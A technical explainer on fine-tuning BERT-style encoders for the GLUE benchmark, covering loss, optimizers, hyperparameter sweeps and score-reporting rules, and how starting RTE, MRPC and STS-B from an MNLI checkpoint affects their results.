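Training needs a single number, the *loss*, that measures how wrong the answer was. For the eight tasks with labels, this is the *cross-entropy*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label:

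loss = −ln p(correct label)

For the bakery pair, the loss is −ln 0.705 = 0.35. If the correct label had been contradiction, the loss would have been 3.35. A new head with random weights gives each of MNLI's three labels a probability of roughly one third, so training starts with a loss near ln 3, or 1.10.

STS-B labels are numbers, so the head has a single output, and the usual loss is the squared difference between that output and the human score. If the model outputs 3.2 for the pair about the man, the dog and the canoe, which has a human score of 1.8, the loss is (3.2 − 1.8)² = 1.96.

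Fine-tuning minimizes cross-entropy or squared error, but GLUE reports measures such as accuracy and correlation. Accuracy can't be used to work out which way to adjust the weights, because a tiny change in them usually leaves every predicted label the same, whereas cross-entropy changes slightly with every weight. As a result, the loss and the reported measure can disagree. For example, an STS-B model whose outputs are all exactly one point too high has a squared error of 1 and a perfect correlation.

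To update the weights, the program computes the *gradient*, which gives the rate at which the loss would change with each weight. It starts at the output. For cross-entropy, the gradient for each score is the label's probability, minus 1 if the label is correct. In the example that is −0.295 for entailment, 0.259 for neutral and 0.035 for contradiction, so the update raises the first score and lowers the other two. The program then works backwards through the head and all the encoder's layers. In its simplest form, the update for each weight w is

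new w = old w − learning rate × gradient

BERT and RoBERTa use Adam, an optimizer that rescales each weight's gradient based on its recent history, so one update usually changes a weight by no more than about the learning rate. For BERT, Devlin and colleagues chose among learning rates from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵, compared with a peak of 10⁻⁴ in pretraining. Small updates help preserve what the encoder learned in pretraining.

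The program averages the loss over a *batch* of examples, typically 32, before each update. One pass through the training set is an *epoch*. With batches of 32, RTE's 2,490 examples give 78 updates per epoch, or 234 in the three epochs that Devlin and colleagues used. MNLI gives 36,816 in three epochs.

Fine-tuning produces a separate model for each task, so eight tasks produce eight full copies of the encoder, about 880 million weights in all for the smaller BERT. Each copy starts from the pretrained weights or, for some small tasks, from the MNLI model. Devlin and colleagues report that, once the pretrained model exists, any result in their paper takes at most an hour on one of Google's specialised processors.

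### Which settings, and which run?

Before training, researchers choose the learning rate, batch size and number of epochs. Many also vary the *weight decay*, which pulls weights slightly towards zero at each update. They usually run a *sweep*, training a model with each combination from a list and comparing the results on the development set. Devlin and colleagues found that datasets with more than 100,000 examples were far less sensitive to these choices than small ones, so tuning matters most for CoLA, MRPC, RTE and STS-B.

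A run can also end before its planned number of epochs. In *early stopping*, the program checks the model on the development set at intervals and keeps the version that did best, in case further training makes it worse. Liu and colleagues trained for up to ten epochs with early stopping. They raised the learning rate gradually over the first 6% of updates and then lowered it steadily to zero.

How often to check the model on the development set is also a choice. Lequeu, Barboule and Piwowarski (2026), in *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders*, followed NeoBERT's routine. They tested the model every 500 updates or ten times per epoch, whichever came sooner, and stopped after 15 checks without improvement or after ten epochs. On RTE with batches of 32, this means a check every seven updates, so a full ten-epoch run tests the model on the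 same 277 development examples more than 100 times.

Hyperparameter sweeps have grown since 2018. *Seq vs Seq* (Weller, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Ettin models, which have from 17 million to 1 billion parameters. Its sweep combined five learning rates, four weight decays, two batch sizes and four epoch counts, for a total of 160 settings per task, or 1,280 runs per model over eight tasks. The researchers did not finish the sweep for DeBERTa-v2-XXL, a comparison model, because it was too big and slow, and most of its GLUE scores are missing from their table.

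Two papers from late 2026 adapted this kind of search. *UltraBERT* (Park, Lee and Kang, 2026) tried 18 settings on each of the four large tasks. On each of the four small tasks, it tried 54 settings with four random seeds per setting, which makes 216 runs for a task such as RTE. *ModernELECTRA* (Shtopko, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) used the Ettin sweep but fixed the weight decay, which left 40 settings, and used one seed throughout.

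For MosaicBERT, Portes and colleagues instead fixed one group of settings per task and used them for nearly every model they compared. They ran a single seed for the three largest tasks and three to five for the others. This takes little compute and treats the models alike, but settings that suit one model may not suit another. On QQP, they had to lower the learning rate for BERT's larger version because training was unstable.

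| Model | Settings tried per task | Seeds | Length of a run | Score reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (Devlin and colleagues) | 4 learning rates | several restarts for the larger version on small tasks | 3 epochs | test score of the run that did best on the development set |
| RoBERTa (Liu and colleagues) | 6 | 5 | up to 10 epochs, early stopping | development median over 5 seeds; also test scores of ensembles |
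| MosaicBERT (Portes and colleagues) | 1, fixed in advance | 1 to 5 | 3 to 10 epochs | development average over seeds |
| NeoBERT variants (Lequeu and colleagues) | 18 | not specified | up to 10 epochs, early stopping | best development score |
| Ettin (Weller and colleagues) | 160 | not specified | 1 to 12 epochs | best development score |
| UltraBERT (Park and colleagues) | 18 on large tasks, 54 on small | 4 on small tasks | 1 to 10 epochs, best checkpoint kept | best development score on large tasks; median of each seed's best on small |
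| ModernELECTRA (Shtopko and colleagues) | 40 | 1 | 1 to 12 epochs | best development score |

The last column matters because the same runs can give different scores under different rules. Suppose that a researcher tries two settings with three seeds each and gets these invented accuracies on RTE:

| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting A | 80 | 84 | 82 | 82 |
| Setting B | 83 | 79 | 81 | 81 |
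| Better of the two | 83 | 84 | 82 | 83 |

Liu and colleagues chose the setting with the best median and reported that median, which here is 82. Park and colleagues took each seed's best score across all settings and reported the median of those scores, which gives 83. Reporting the best single run gives 84. The second method can never give a lower figure than the first, because each seed's best score is at least as high as its score under any single setting.

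The rules also differ in how they treat failed runs. A median of five hardly changes if one or two runs score no better than guessing, whereas an average drops sharply. If four runs score 80 and one scores 50, the median is 80 and the average is 74. Portes and colleagues reported averages, but they dropped runs of BERT's larger version that failed to converge or had outlying scores. With the restarts that Devlin and colleagues used, failed runs don't affect the reported score either, because only the best run counts.

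Groups that all report a GLUE score also differ in smaller choices. Park and colleagues cut inputs off after 128 word pieces, Portes and colleagues after 256, and Shtopko and colleagues after 512. For MRPC, Park and colleagues reported accuracy, while Shtopko and colleagues averaged accuracy and F1 for their own models. For STS-B, Park and colleagues used Pearson correlation, while Shtopko and colleagues used Spearman correlation.

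### Development set or leaderboard?

A paper can report development-set scores or the test scores that GLUE's website returns. Devlin and colleagues reported test scores and used the development set only to choose among their runs.

Liu and colleagues reported both development-set and leaderboard results for RoBERTa, using a different procedure for each. For the development sets, they trained single models and gave the median score. For the leaderboard, they searched a somewhat wider range of settings and combined the predictions of five to seven models per task, a method called an *ensemble*. They also switched QNLI to an easier form in which the model ranks candidate sentences, as other leading entries had done. On the development set, they kept QNLI as ordinary classification so that readers could compare the result with BERT's. RoBERTa scored 94.7 on QNLI's development set with classification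 and 98.9 on the test set with ranking and an ensemble.

Most later papers on encoders, including the five in the table that came after RoBERTa, report only development scores. This is probably because a development score is available as soon as a run ends, while the website accepts only two submissions a day. Park and colleagues, for example, used GLUE to compare models at many stages of pretraining, in three sizes and with different shares of the text hidden. Uploading twenty such variants would take ten days, and they would still need a development score for each one to choose its settings.

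Once the published scores for older models are development scores, researchers need development scores for a new model to make a like-for-like comparison. Park and colleagues took most of their GLUE scores for older models from earlier papers, and Shtopko and colleagues copied theirs too. Leaderboard entries that depend on ensembles and special treatment of individual tasks are also a poor basis for comparing pretrained models.

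Researchers use the development set to pick the best settings, and sometimes the best checkpoint within a run. They then report the best score on that same set, which tends to be somewhat too high.

### What happens to WNLI?

Ordinary fine-tuning fails on WNLI, the pronoun task with the misleading development set. Researchers have handled it in three ways.

The simplest way to handle WNLI is to ignore the text and always give the more common answer. Devlin and colleagues did this for BERT's leaderboard entry, which scored the usual 65.1% on the task. They left WNLI out of the average in their paper, explaining that this was fairer to GPT. The larger BERT model therefore has an official score of 80.5 but an average of 82.1 in the paper, partly because the paper also counts MNLI's two test sets as separate entries. With MNLI counted once, the eight tasks average 81.6.

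A second approach is to change the task. Liu and colleagues found the sentence-pair format hard to work with, so they used a version of the data from SuperGLUE that marks the pronoun and the phrase it might refer to. They trained RoBERTa with a ranking loss that Kocijan and colleagues had introduced in *A Surprisingly Robust Trick for Winograd Schema Challenge*. In the puzzle about the councilmen who feared violence, a language-processing program finds the other noun phrases, such as "the demonstrators" and "a permit," and the model learns to score "the city councilmen" above each of them. In general, a margin ranking loss has the form

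loss = max(0, m − score of right phrase + score of wrong phrase)

where m is the required margin. The loss is zero once the right phrase is ahead by at least m.

This method requires the correct phrase, but an example labeled "not entailment" only identifies a wrong one. Liu and colleagues therefore had to discard more than half of an already tiny training set. They added no other pronoun data, although they thought it might help. RoBERTa still reached 91.3% on the development set, and its ensemble 89.0% on the test set.

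RoBERTa's score of 89.0 on WNLI helped give it the highest leaderboard average at the time, 88.5, just ahead of the 88.4 of XLNet, a rival pretrained model. If it had scored 65.1 on WNLI, its average would have been about 85.8, the lowest of the four leading systems that Liu and colleagues compared.

Papers that report only development scores usually drop WNLI. Portes and colleagues did so because it is very small and has many adversarial examples, and they described GLUE as having "8 (originally 9) tasks." Park and colleagues cited BERT as their precedent, and Lequeu and colleagues called the exclusion standard practice. So in recent papers on encoders, a "GLUE average" is usually an average over eight development sets, while a leaderboard score covers nine test sets.

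## How is a small task trained from an MNLI checkpoint?

Ordinary fine-tuning starts every GLUE task from the same pretrained weights (*pretrained initialization*). For RTE, MRPC and STS-B, many researchers instead start with the encoder from a *checkpoint*, a saved copy of a model's weights, that they have already fine-tuned on MNLI (*MNLI initialization*). The rest of the procedure stays the same.

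### The steps

1. Fine-tune the pretrained model on MNLI's 392,702 training pairs, using a head with three outputs.
2. Keep the checkpoint that scores best on MNLI's development set.
3. Save its encoder and discard its three-output head.
4. Attach a new head with random weights. RTE and MRPC need two outputs, and STS-B needs one.
5. Start a new optimizer and a new learning-rate schedule.
6. Fine-tune the encoder and the new head together on the small task's own training set, choosing settings on that task's development set.

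The three small tasks each start from the MNLI checkpoint, not from one another, so their order doesn't matter. Each pretrained model needs its own MNLI checkpoint. When Weller and colleagues compared encoders of different sizes, for example, they had to finish each model's MNLI runs before starting its runs on the three small tasks.

Step 5 needs a new optimizer because Adam scales its updates by each weight's recent gradients, which at the end of step 1 come from a different task. Many schedules also lower the learning rate to zero by the end of a run, so a model that continued on such a schedule would stop learning.

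Anyone reporting a full set of GLUE scores has to train a model on MNLI anyway, because it is one of the nine tasks, so starting the small tasks from that model's checkpoint adds almost no work.

The small-task runs share a checkpoint, so chance variation in its training affects them all. Portes and colleagues used one random seed for MNLI and five for each of the three small tasks. If all five RTE runs started from that one MNLI run, the spread in their results shows how much the new head and the order of the RTE examples matter, but not how much a different MNLI run would change the results.

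### One RTE pair

One RTE example has the premise "No Weapons of Mass Destruction Found in Iraq Yet," the hypothesis "Weapons of Mass Destruction Found in Iraq," and the label "not entailment." The smaller BERT, already fine-tuned on MNLI, turns this pair into a vector c of 768 numbers at the start marker. From c, the MNLI head might compute probabilities of 0.04 for entailment, 0.10 for neutral and 0.86 for contradiction (the numbers are invented).

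The researcher now replaces that head, which has 3 × 768 = 2,304 weights, with one that has 2 × 768 = 1,536 random weights. The encoder keeps all 110 million of its weights, including the vectors for word pieces and positions and all 12 layers, so it produces the same c for this pair as before.

The new head has not yet learned to use c. Its random weights are small, so both scores are near zero, each label gets a probability of about 0.5, and the loss is about ln 2, or 0.69. The model again performs at about chance on RTE, even though its encoder separates contradictions from entailments.

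The first update starts to correct this. The gradient is about −0.5 for the correct label's score and 0.5 for the other. In the simplest form of the update, the program adds learning rate × 0.5 × c to the head's "not entailment" row and subtracts the same amount from its "entailment" row. This also shifts the predictions for other pairs with vectors similar to c towards "not entailment." The encoder's weights change too, but over far fewer updates than on MNLI.

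For RTE, a researcher could instead keep the old head and get an answer without any training on RTE by adding its probabilities for neutral and contradiction, which here gives 0.96 for "not entailment." But the labels for MRPC and STS-B do not correspond to MNLI's in this way, and with a new head the same program can handle all three tasks. A new head also removes the risk of confusing two datasets' label numbers.

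### Why these three tasks?

RTE, MRPC and STS-B have two things in common: their examples are sentence pairs, as in MNLI, and they have little training data.

| | Fewer than 10,000 training examples | More than 60,000 training examples |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence | CoLA | SST-2 |
| Two sentences | RTE, MRPC, STS-B, WNLI | QNLI, QQP, MNLI itself |

RTE is nearly the same task as MNLI. MRPC and STS-B compare the meanings of two sentences, which is closely related to entailment because two sentences mean the same thing if each entails the other. Portes and colleagues said they started all three from an MNLI checkpoint because the tasks deal with sentence pairs and the extra stage consistently improved results.

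WNLI also fits this description, but most recent papers leave it out.

*Sentence Encoders on STILTs* (Phang, Févry and Bowman, 2018) provides the best early evidence on the other four tasks. Training BERT-Large on MNLI before the target task lowered the CoLA development score from 62.1 to 59.8 and made almost no difference to QQP, which has nearly as much training data as MNLI.

Training on MNLI first raised development scores by 0.7 points on SST-2 and 1.1 points on QNLI. On the test set, however, SST-2 scored 0.6 points lower than plain BERT, and QNLI scored the same. The test scores therefore don't support starting either task from an MNLI checkpoint.

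### From a footnote to a custom

In the BERT paper, Devlin and colleagues had already fine-tuned a model in two stages. They trained their SQuAD leaderboard system first on TriviaQA and then on SQuAD, both question-answering datasets. The TriviaQA stage added only 0.1 to 0.4 points of F1. SQuAD has about 100,000 questions, so it needed the extra data less than RTE would.

Phang and colleagues quote a footnote in the same paper that mentions unpublished GLUE experiments with "substantial improvements on RTE from multitask training with MNLI." In those experiments, the model learned the two tasks together rather than one after the other.

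Phang and colleagues named the sequential version STILTs, for Supplementary Training on Intermediate Labeled-data Tasks. An *intermediate task* is a labelled task on which a pretrained model trains before it goes on to the task of interest. Earlier researchers had trained sentence encoders on inference data, which is why MNLI was an obvious candidate, but Phang and colleagues did not assume that it would be the best one. They tried four intermediate tasks:

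- MNLI;
- SNLI, the older inference dataset based on image captions;
- QQP;
- a task they built themselves, in which the model has to tell real sentences from sentences with two to four pairs of words swapped.

The last of these had 600,000 sentences from the same collection of books that BERT and GPT were pretrained on, so the researchers could change the task without changing the kind of text.

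STILTs tested all four intermediate tasks with BERT, GPT and ELMo. BERT and GPT were trained for up to three epochs on the intermediate task and up to three more on the final one. For each GLUE task, the paper submitted whichever version did best on the development set, which could be the one with no intermediate task. The best starting point depended on the model. For STS-B, the larger BERT did best after MNLI, while GPT did best after SNLI.

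RoBERTa replaced the search with a fixed rule of starting from its MNLI model for RTE, STS-B and MRPC. Liu and colleagues reported that they "found it helpful" and used this method for their July 2019 leaderboard entry. Their development scores came from models fine-tuned only on each task's own data, so the two sets of GLUE results have different starting points for these three tasks.

Liu and colleagues also stressed that their entry used only single-task fine-tuning, unlike many of its rivals. They never trained the model on two tasks at once, but their RTE model had already been trained on MNLI's labels. "Single-task" in a paper from this period therefore does not guarantee that a model was trained on only one labelled dataset.

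Later encoder papers also started these three tasks from an MNLI checkpoint, but for development scores. Portes and colleagues did this for MosaicBERT in 2023 and cited earlier work as precedent, including a 2021 recipe for training a large BERT in 24 hours on eight graphics cards. Warner, Chaffin and colleagues did the same in *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (2024) for ModernBERT, an encoder that can read much longer texts than BERT. In 2025, Weller and colleagues followed ModernBERT's example for the Ettin models. They used the checkpoint with the highest MNLI accuracy from their sweep of 160 settings, which isn't necessarily the best starting point for RTE.

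*Get More for Less* (Kang, Just and colleagues, 2024) studied how to choose unlabelled text for a short extra round of pretraining before fine-tuning. For RTE and MRPC, but not STS-B, it started from a BERT already fine-tuned on MNLI, although it cited RoBERTa, which used MNLI for all three tasks, as a precedent. The extra pretraining apparently came after MNLI, so the model was trained on labelled data, then unlabelled text, then labelled data again. Because "initialized from MNLI" can cover different tasks and different orders of training, a reader has to check both.

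### Training on both tasks at once

The oldest alternative is the one in BERT's footnote: multi-task learning, with MNLI and RTE sharing one encoder.

Phang and colleagues used GPT to compare joint training on MNLI and RTE with the sequential method. As in GLUE's joint baselines, the larger task, MNLI, got proportionally more steps, so only about one step in 159 used RTE. They also tried joint training followed by more training on RTE alone.

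| Training of GPT | RTE accuracy |
|---|---|
| RTE only | 54.2 |
| MNLI, then RTE | 70.4 |
| MNLI and RTE together | 68.6 |
| MNLI and RTE together, then RTE | 67.5 |

All three ways of using MNLI were far better than not using it. The differences among them are small, since on 277 development examples the gap between 70.4 and 68.6 is five correct answers. Phang and colleagues did not give RTE's loss extra weight, and they noted that they had not looked at other ways of balancing the tasks, so their result is weak evidence that the sequential method is more accurate.

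The sequential method has a clearer advantage in compute, because a single MNLI checkpoint can serve as the starting point for all three small tasks. Training each task jointly with MNLI requires going through MNLI's data three times.

### Starting from a LoRA adapter

LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, leaves the pretrained weights fixed and adds to some of the network's weight tables a correction made by multiplying two much thinner tables. Only the thin tables, together called an *adapter*, learn during fine-tuning. For a pretrained table W, the network uses

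W′ = W + BA

If W has 768 rows and 768 columns, it contains 589,824 weights. With a *rank* of 8, B has 768 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 768 columns. Together they have 12,288 weights, 2.1% as many as W.

In an ordinary LoRA run, B starts at zero, so W′ initially equals W and the model begins as the pretrained model. For MNLI initialization, the researcher first trains an adapter on MNLI, then starts the small task with that adapter's values of A and B and a new head. W keeps its pretrained values throughout, so only the adapter carries over from MNLI, and it is small enough to store separately for every task.

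Another option is to add the MNLI correction to W permanently and start a new adapter at zero. Both options compute the same thing at the first step, but continuing with the old adapter limits each weight matrix's total change from the pretrained model to rank 8, while adding a second adapter allows up to rank 16. Two LoRA results can therefore differ in starting point as well as method, which matters when a paper compares LoRA with full fine-tuning.

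### Mixing MNLI weights with pretrained weights

The methods so far start from either the MNLI weights or the pretrained weights. In the ModernELECTRA paper, Shtopko and colleagues instead started MRPC, STS-B and RTE from a mixture of the two. They followed WiSE-FT, a 2022 method for averaging a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning. For each weight in the encoder, the starting value is

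θ_start = (1 − α) × θ_pretrained + α × θ_MNLI

where α is the share given to MNLI. If α is 0, this is pretrained initialization, and if α is 1, it is ordinary MNLI initialization. Shtopko and colleagues used 0.9 for the word vectors and the main body of the network. If a weight was 0.200 after pretraining and 0.230 after MNLI, for example, its starting value would be 0.1 × 0.200 + 0.9 × 0.230 = 0.227.

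The same formula can be written as

θ_start = θ_pretrained + α × (θ_MNLI − θ_pretrained)

This form makes it clearer that the model keeps 90% of the change that MNLI training made to each weight and undoes the other 10%. The aim is probably to recover some of what the model learned in pretraining and lost during MNLI training. Averaging makes sense here because one set of weights was trained from the other through small updates, so each weight still has much the same function in both. In two networks trained separately from random weights, corresponding weights would not usually have the same function, and the average could be useless.

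Shtopko and colleagues made one exception, for the vectors their encoders learn for the distance between two word pieces. Similar distances are grouped into "buckets." They set α to 1 for these vectors, so the small tasks start with MNLI's values unchanged. They did not mix the heads, since the pretrained model has no MNLI head to average with and each small task gets a new head.

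## How much does MNLI initialization gain?

In the first published experiments, starting from an MNLI checkpoint raised BERT's test accuracy on RTE by ten points, but its scores on MRPC and STS-B by only about one point each. When researchers repeated the comparison in 2020 with a better pretrained encoder, even the gain on RTE was only 1.2 points.

### Development-set results

Most of the evidence comes from the STILTs experiments of Phang and colleagues. They tested BERT, GPT and ELMo with and without training on each of four intermediate tasks. Because BERT-Large is unstable on small datasets, they trained it 20 times from each starting point on CoLA, MRPC, STS-B and RTE, and reported the run with the best development score.

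In the table, the two figures for MRPC are accuracy and F1, and the two for STS-B are Pearson and Spearman correlation.

| Model | Starting point | RTE | MRPC | STS-B | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Large | pretrained | 70.0 | 89.0 / 92.3 | 90.3 / 90.1 | 62.1 |
| | MNLI | 83.4 | 89.5 / 92.3 | 91.0 / 90.8 | 59.8 |
| Smaller BERT | pretrained | 68.6 | 86.8 / 90.9 | 88.9 / 88.5 | 55.2 |
| | MNLI | 79.1 | 88.5 / 91.9 | 90.3 / 90.2 | 59.0 |
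| GPT | pretrained | 58.1 | 80.1 / 85.9 | 86.4 / 86.5 | 50.2 |
| | MNLI | 67.9 | 87.3 / 90.8 | 88.1 / 88.0 | 45.7 |
| ELMo | pretrained | 50.9 | 69.9 / 80.6 | 64.5 / 64.4 | 15.6 |
| | MNLI | 56.3 | 73.5 / 83.0 | 75.2 / 75.8 | 16.4 |

BERT-Large gained 13.4 points on RTE, or 37 more correct answers out of 277. On MRPC, it got two more pairs right out of 408, and its F1 did not change.

GPT and ELMo gained more than BERT-Large on MRPC and STS-B, where they had more room to improve. Before MNLI initialization, ELMo's scores on MRPC are about what a program would get by calling every pair equivalent. But BERT-Large gained the most on RTE, where ELMo ended at 56.3%, not far above guessing. ELMo scored only 69.4 on MNLI, against 86.2 for BERT-Large, so it had learned less that could help with RTE.

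CoLA shows no consistent effect. BERT-Large and GPT lost points, while the smaller BERT gained 3.8.

The size of the RTE gain is less certain than it appears from the table. In a separate experiment, Phang and colleagues limited each training set to 5,000 examples. RTE and MRPC are already smaller than that, so for these two tasks the experiment repeated the first one. This time BERT-Large's best run without MNLI scored 74.0 on RTE, four points higher than before, while its best run with MNLI again scored 83.4. The gain was 9.4 points instead of 13.4. On MRPC, the gain in accuracy rose from 0.5 points to 2.2. Even the best score from 20 runs can vary by several points on development sets this small.

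The same caution applies to the comparison of sequential and joint training, which uses a baseline of 54.2 for GPT trained on RTE alone. Elsewhere in their paper, Phang and colleagues give 57.8 for what appears to be the same model and training. With that baseline, the gain from training on MNLI and then RTE would be 12.6 points instead of 16.2.

### Is MNLI the best intermediate task?

For RTE, it was the best of the four that Phang and colleagues tried. The table gives development accuracy on RTE.

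| Intermediate task | BERT-Large | GPT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.0 | 58.1 |
| Real or scrambled sentences | 59.6 | 66.1 |
| QQP | 74.7 | 62.8 |
| SNLI | 80.1 | 65.7 |
| MNLI | 83.4 | 67.9 |

BERT-Large gained far more from the two inference datasets, MNLI and SNLI, than from the others. The gain from SNLI was three quarters of the gain from MNLI, even though SNLI's image captions are quite unlike RTE's text. Training on the scrambled-sentence task lowered BERT-Large's score by ten points, so extra labelled training does not always help.

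GPT, by contrast, gained 8.0 points from the scrambled-sentence task, which doesn't involve entailment, and 9.8 from MNLI. Much of its gain on RTE may therefore have little to do with learning inference.

Phang and colleagues included QQP because they thought a paraphrase task might help with MRPC and STS-B. After QQP, BERT-Large scored 88.7 accuracy and 92.0 F1 on MRPC, slightly worse than with no intermediate task. On STS-B it did almost exactly as well as after MNLI. *Merging by Matching Models in Task Parameter Subspaces* (2023) also suggests that QQP is a poor choice for improving RTE. It fine-tuned one BERT on each task and combined the two sets of weights, and most ways of combining them improved RTE very little when the other task was QQP.

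### Smaller training sets

Phang and colleagues also limited the training sets to 1,000 examples to test whether an intermediate task helps more when labelled data is scarce. The table shows scores without and with MNLI, using accuracy for MRPC and Pearson correlation for STS-B.

| Model | Training examples | RTE | MRPC | STS-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Large | all | 70.0 → 83.4 | 89.0 → 89.5 | 90.3 → 91.0 |
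| | at most 5,000 | 74.0 → 83.4 | 87.3 → 89.5 | 90.2 → 91.1 |
| | at most 1,000 | 69.0 → 82.7 | 83.8 → 85.5 | 88.1 → 88.7 |
| GPT | all | 58.1 → 67.9 | 80.1 → 87.3 | 86.4 → 88.1 |
| | at most 5,000 | 56.3 → 70.4 | 81.4 → 86.8 | 87.6 → 88.8 |
| | at most 1,000 | 54.9 → 63.2 | 70.1 → 79.2 | 80.8 → 86.2 |

After training on MNLI, BERT-Large scored 82.7 on RTE with only 1,000 RTE training examples. This was 0.7 points below its score with all 2,490 examples, and much higher than its score with all 2,490 but no MNLI training.

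Phang and colleagues concluded that intermediate tasks generally help more when data is scarce. That holds for GPT on STS-B, where the gain grew from 1.7 points to 5.4, and to a lesser extent on MRPC. The pattern is hard to see for BERT-Large on any of the three tasks. If the best starting point is chosen for every task, BERT-Large's average gain over the nine tasks grows from 1.8 points with all the data to 3.1 with 1,000 examples. But most of that growth comes from MNLI as the *final* task. With only 1,000 MNLI examples, BERT-Large scored 69.7 without an intermediate task and 78.6 after training on SNLI, a nearly identical task.

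Training on MNLI first also hurt CoLA scores more when data was scarce. With 1,000 CoLA examples, it lowered BERT-Large's score from 54.0 to 44.0 and GPT's from 33.4 to 13.3.

### Where the test-set gain came from

The leaderboard entry by Phang and colleagues, which used the best starting point for each task, scored 81.8, compared with 80.4 for the original BERT entry. Both scores use the first release of QNLI, so they differ slightly from the leaderboard's. The table shows the difference for each task, averaging the two metrics where a task has two.

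| Task | BERT | BERT on STILTs | Change | Intermediate task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 70.1 | 80.1 | +10.0 | MNLI |
| CoLA | 60.5 | 62.1 | +1.6 | none |
| STS-B | 87.05 | 88.5 | +1.45 | MNLI |
| MRPC | 87.35 | 88.25 | +0.9 | MNLI |
| QNLI | 91.1 | 91.1 | 0 | MNLI |
| WNLI | 65.1 | 65.1 | 0 | none |
| QQP | 80.7 | 80.65 | −0.05 | none |
| MNLI | 86.3 | 86.0 | −0.3 | none |
| SST-2 | 94.9 | 94.3 | −0.6 | MNLI |
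| Sum | 723.1 | 736.1 | +13.0 | |

The nine task scores rose by a total of 13.0 points, which raised their average, the GLUE score, by 1.4. RTE accounted for 10.0 of those points. Without RTE's gain, the GLUE score would have risen by only 0.3.

The second-largest gain, on CoLA, cannot be due to an intermediate task, because the CoLA model did not have one. It may have come from extra runs, since Phang and colleagues trained BERT-Large 100 times on each small task before choosing which models to submit. The extra runs may also have helped their RTE, STS-B and MRPC entries a little, so the table does not isolate the effect of MNLI. On RTE, though, the gain of 300 correct answers out of 3,000 is too large for extra runs to explain much of it.

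GPT's test score rose by twice as much, from 74.1 to 76.9, and the gain was less concentrated. Summed across the nine tasks, the gain was about 25 points, of which RTE contributed 13.1, MRPC 6.7 and STS-B about 4.

### Fewer failed runs

Phang and colleagues also plotted the scores of all 20 BERT-Large runs on each small task. The scores varied much less after training on MNLI, largely because fewer runs were *degenerate*, meaning that they scored about as well as guessing. With training sets of at most 5,000 examples, the number of degenerate runs fell from five to one on SST-2 and from two to none on STS-B. CoLA scores also varied less, although the best one fell.

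Reporting the best of 20 runs hides this benefit. In *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020) trained BERT-Large on RTE with 50 random seeds, and 48% of the runs scored below 55%. At that rate, the chance that all 20 runs would score that low is less than one in a million, so the best run looks fine. A researcher who trains only once has about an even chance of getting a useless result.

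Zhang and colleagues traced most of these failures to BERT's version of the Adam optimizer. Adam keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and another of the gradient's square. Both start at zero, so they are too small at first, and the original Adam corrects for this. BERT's version leaves out the correction. With Adam's usual settings, this makes update number t too large by a factor of

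(1 − 0.9ᵗ) / √(1 − 0.999ᵗ)

The factor is 3.2 at the first update and 6.5 at the tenth. Three epochs of RTE take only 234 updates, and the factor is still 2.2 at the last one. MNLI takes 36,816 updates, and the factor is very close to 1 for most of them, which helps explain why training on MNLI was stable.

Zhang and colleagues no longer saw degenerate runs once they restored the correction. *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT* (2020) also describes a simple change to the training recipe that made results on RTE, MRPC and CoLA much more consistent over 25 seeds. Stability is therefore no longer a strong reason to start from an MNLI checkpoint.

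### Does the gain survive better fine-tuning?

If MNLI initialization helped mainly by preventing failed runs, its advantage should have shrunk once the optimizer was corrected. Zhang and colleagues tested this with the corrected Adam. They split each development set in half, chose settings on one half, tested on the other, and averaged the test scores of 20 runs.

| Starting point of BERT-Large | RTE | MRPC | STS-B | CoLA |
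|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 69.5 | 90.8 | 89.0 | 63.0 |
| MNLI | 81.8 | 91.8 | 89.2 | 63.9 |

RTE still gained 12.3 points. This comparison is better evidence than the STILTs scores because it uses average runs rather than the best ones, and tests on examples that were not used to choose settings.

The other gains were a point or less. All four gains were statistically significant, but the test covers only variation between training runs, not the choice of test examples. On STS-B, Zhang and colleagues found that simply training for longer without MNLI worked better, scoring 89.6. Longer training raised RTE only to 72.3, so it does not replace MNLI on that task.

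In all of these comparisons, BERT-Large gained between 9 and 14 points on RTE, at most about 2 on MRPC, and at most about 1.5 on STS-B.

### A stronger encoder gains less

In *MPNet*, Song, Tan and colleagues (2020) introduced an encoder the size of the smaller BERT, pretrained on 160 gigabytes of text instead of BERT's 16. They started RTE, STS-B and MRPC from an MNLI checkpoint, as RoBERTa's developers had done, then repeated the three tasks without it for a fairer comparison with other models. These are test-set scores, with accuracy for RTE and MRPC and Pearson correlation for STS-B.

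| Starting point of MPNet | RTE | STS-B | MRPC | Average of eight tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 81.0 | 90.7 | 89.1 | 86.5 |
| Pretrained | 79.8 | 90.7 | 88.7 | 86.3 |

MNLI initialization added 1.2 points on RTE, 0.4 on MRPC and nothing on STS-B. With or without it, MPNet's average was higher than the 85.8 of ELECTRA, another encoder.

Without MNLI, MPNet scored almost as well on RTE as the 80.1 that BERT-Large had reached with it on the same test set. Song and colleagues fine-tuned MPNet for 10 or 15 epochs instead of three, but longer training had done little for BERT-Large on RTE, so MPNet's better pretraining is the more likely reason it had less to gain. However, this is one experiment on one model and does not show how quickly the benefit shrinks as pretraining improves.

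### Encoders from 2024 to 2026

No comparable experiment has turned up for ModernBERT or the other encoders released since 2024, although their developers still use MNLI checkpoints. *NeoBERT* describes using one for QNLI as well as the usual three tasks. NeoBERT's developers trained ten successive versions of their model to measure the effect of pretraining changes, such as more data and a different tokenizer, but these experiments did not compare starting points for the small tasks.

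*LoRA-XS* (2024) allows a rough comparison, though with RoBERTa-large. LoRA-XS is a variant of LoRA that can train as few as 1,500 added weights. In that smallest form, it reached a median accuracy of 87.75 on MRPC when it started from an MNLI checkpoint. In a separate experiment, apparently without MNLI, the best setting reached 87.50, which is lower by one sentence pair out of 408.

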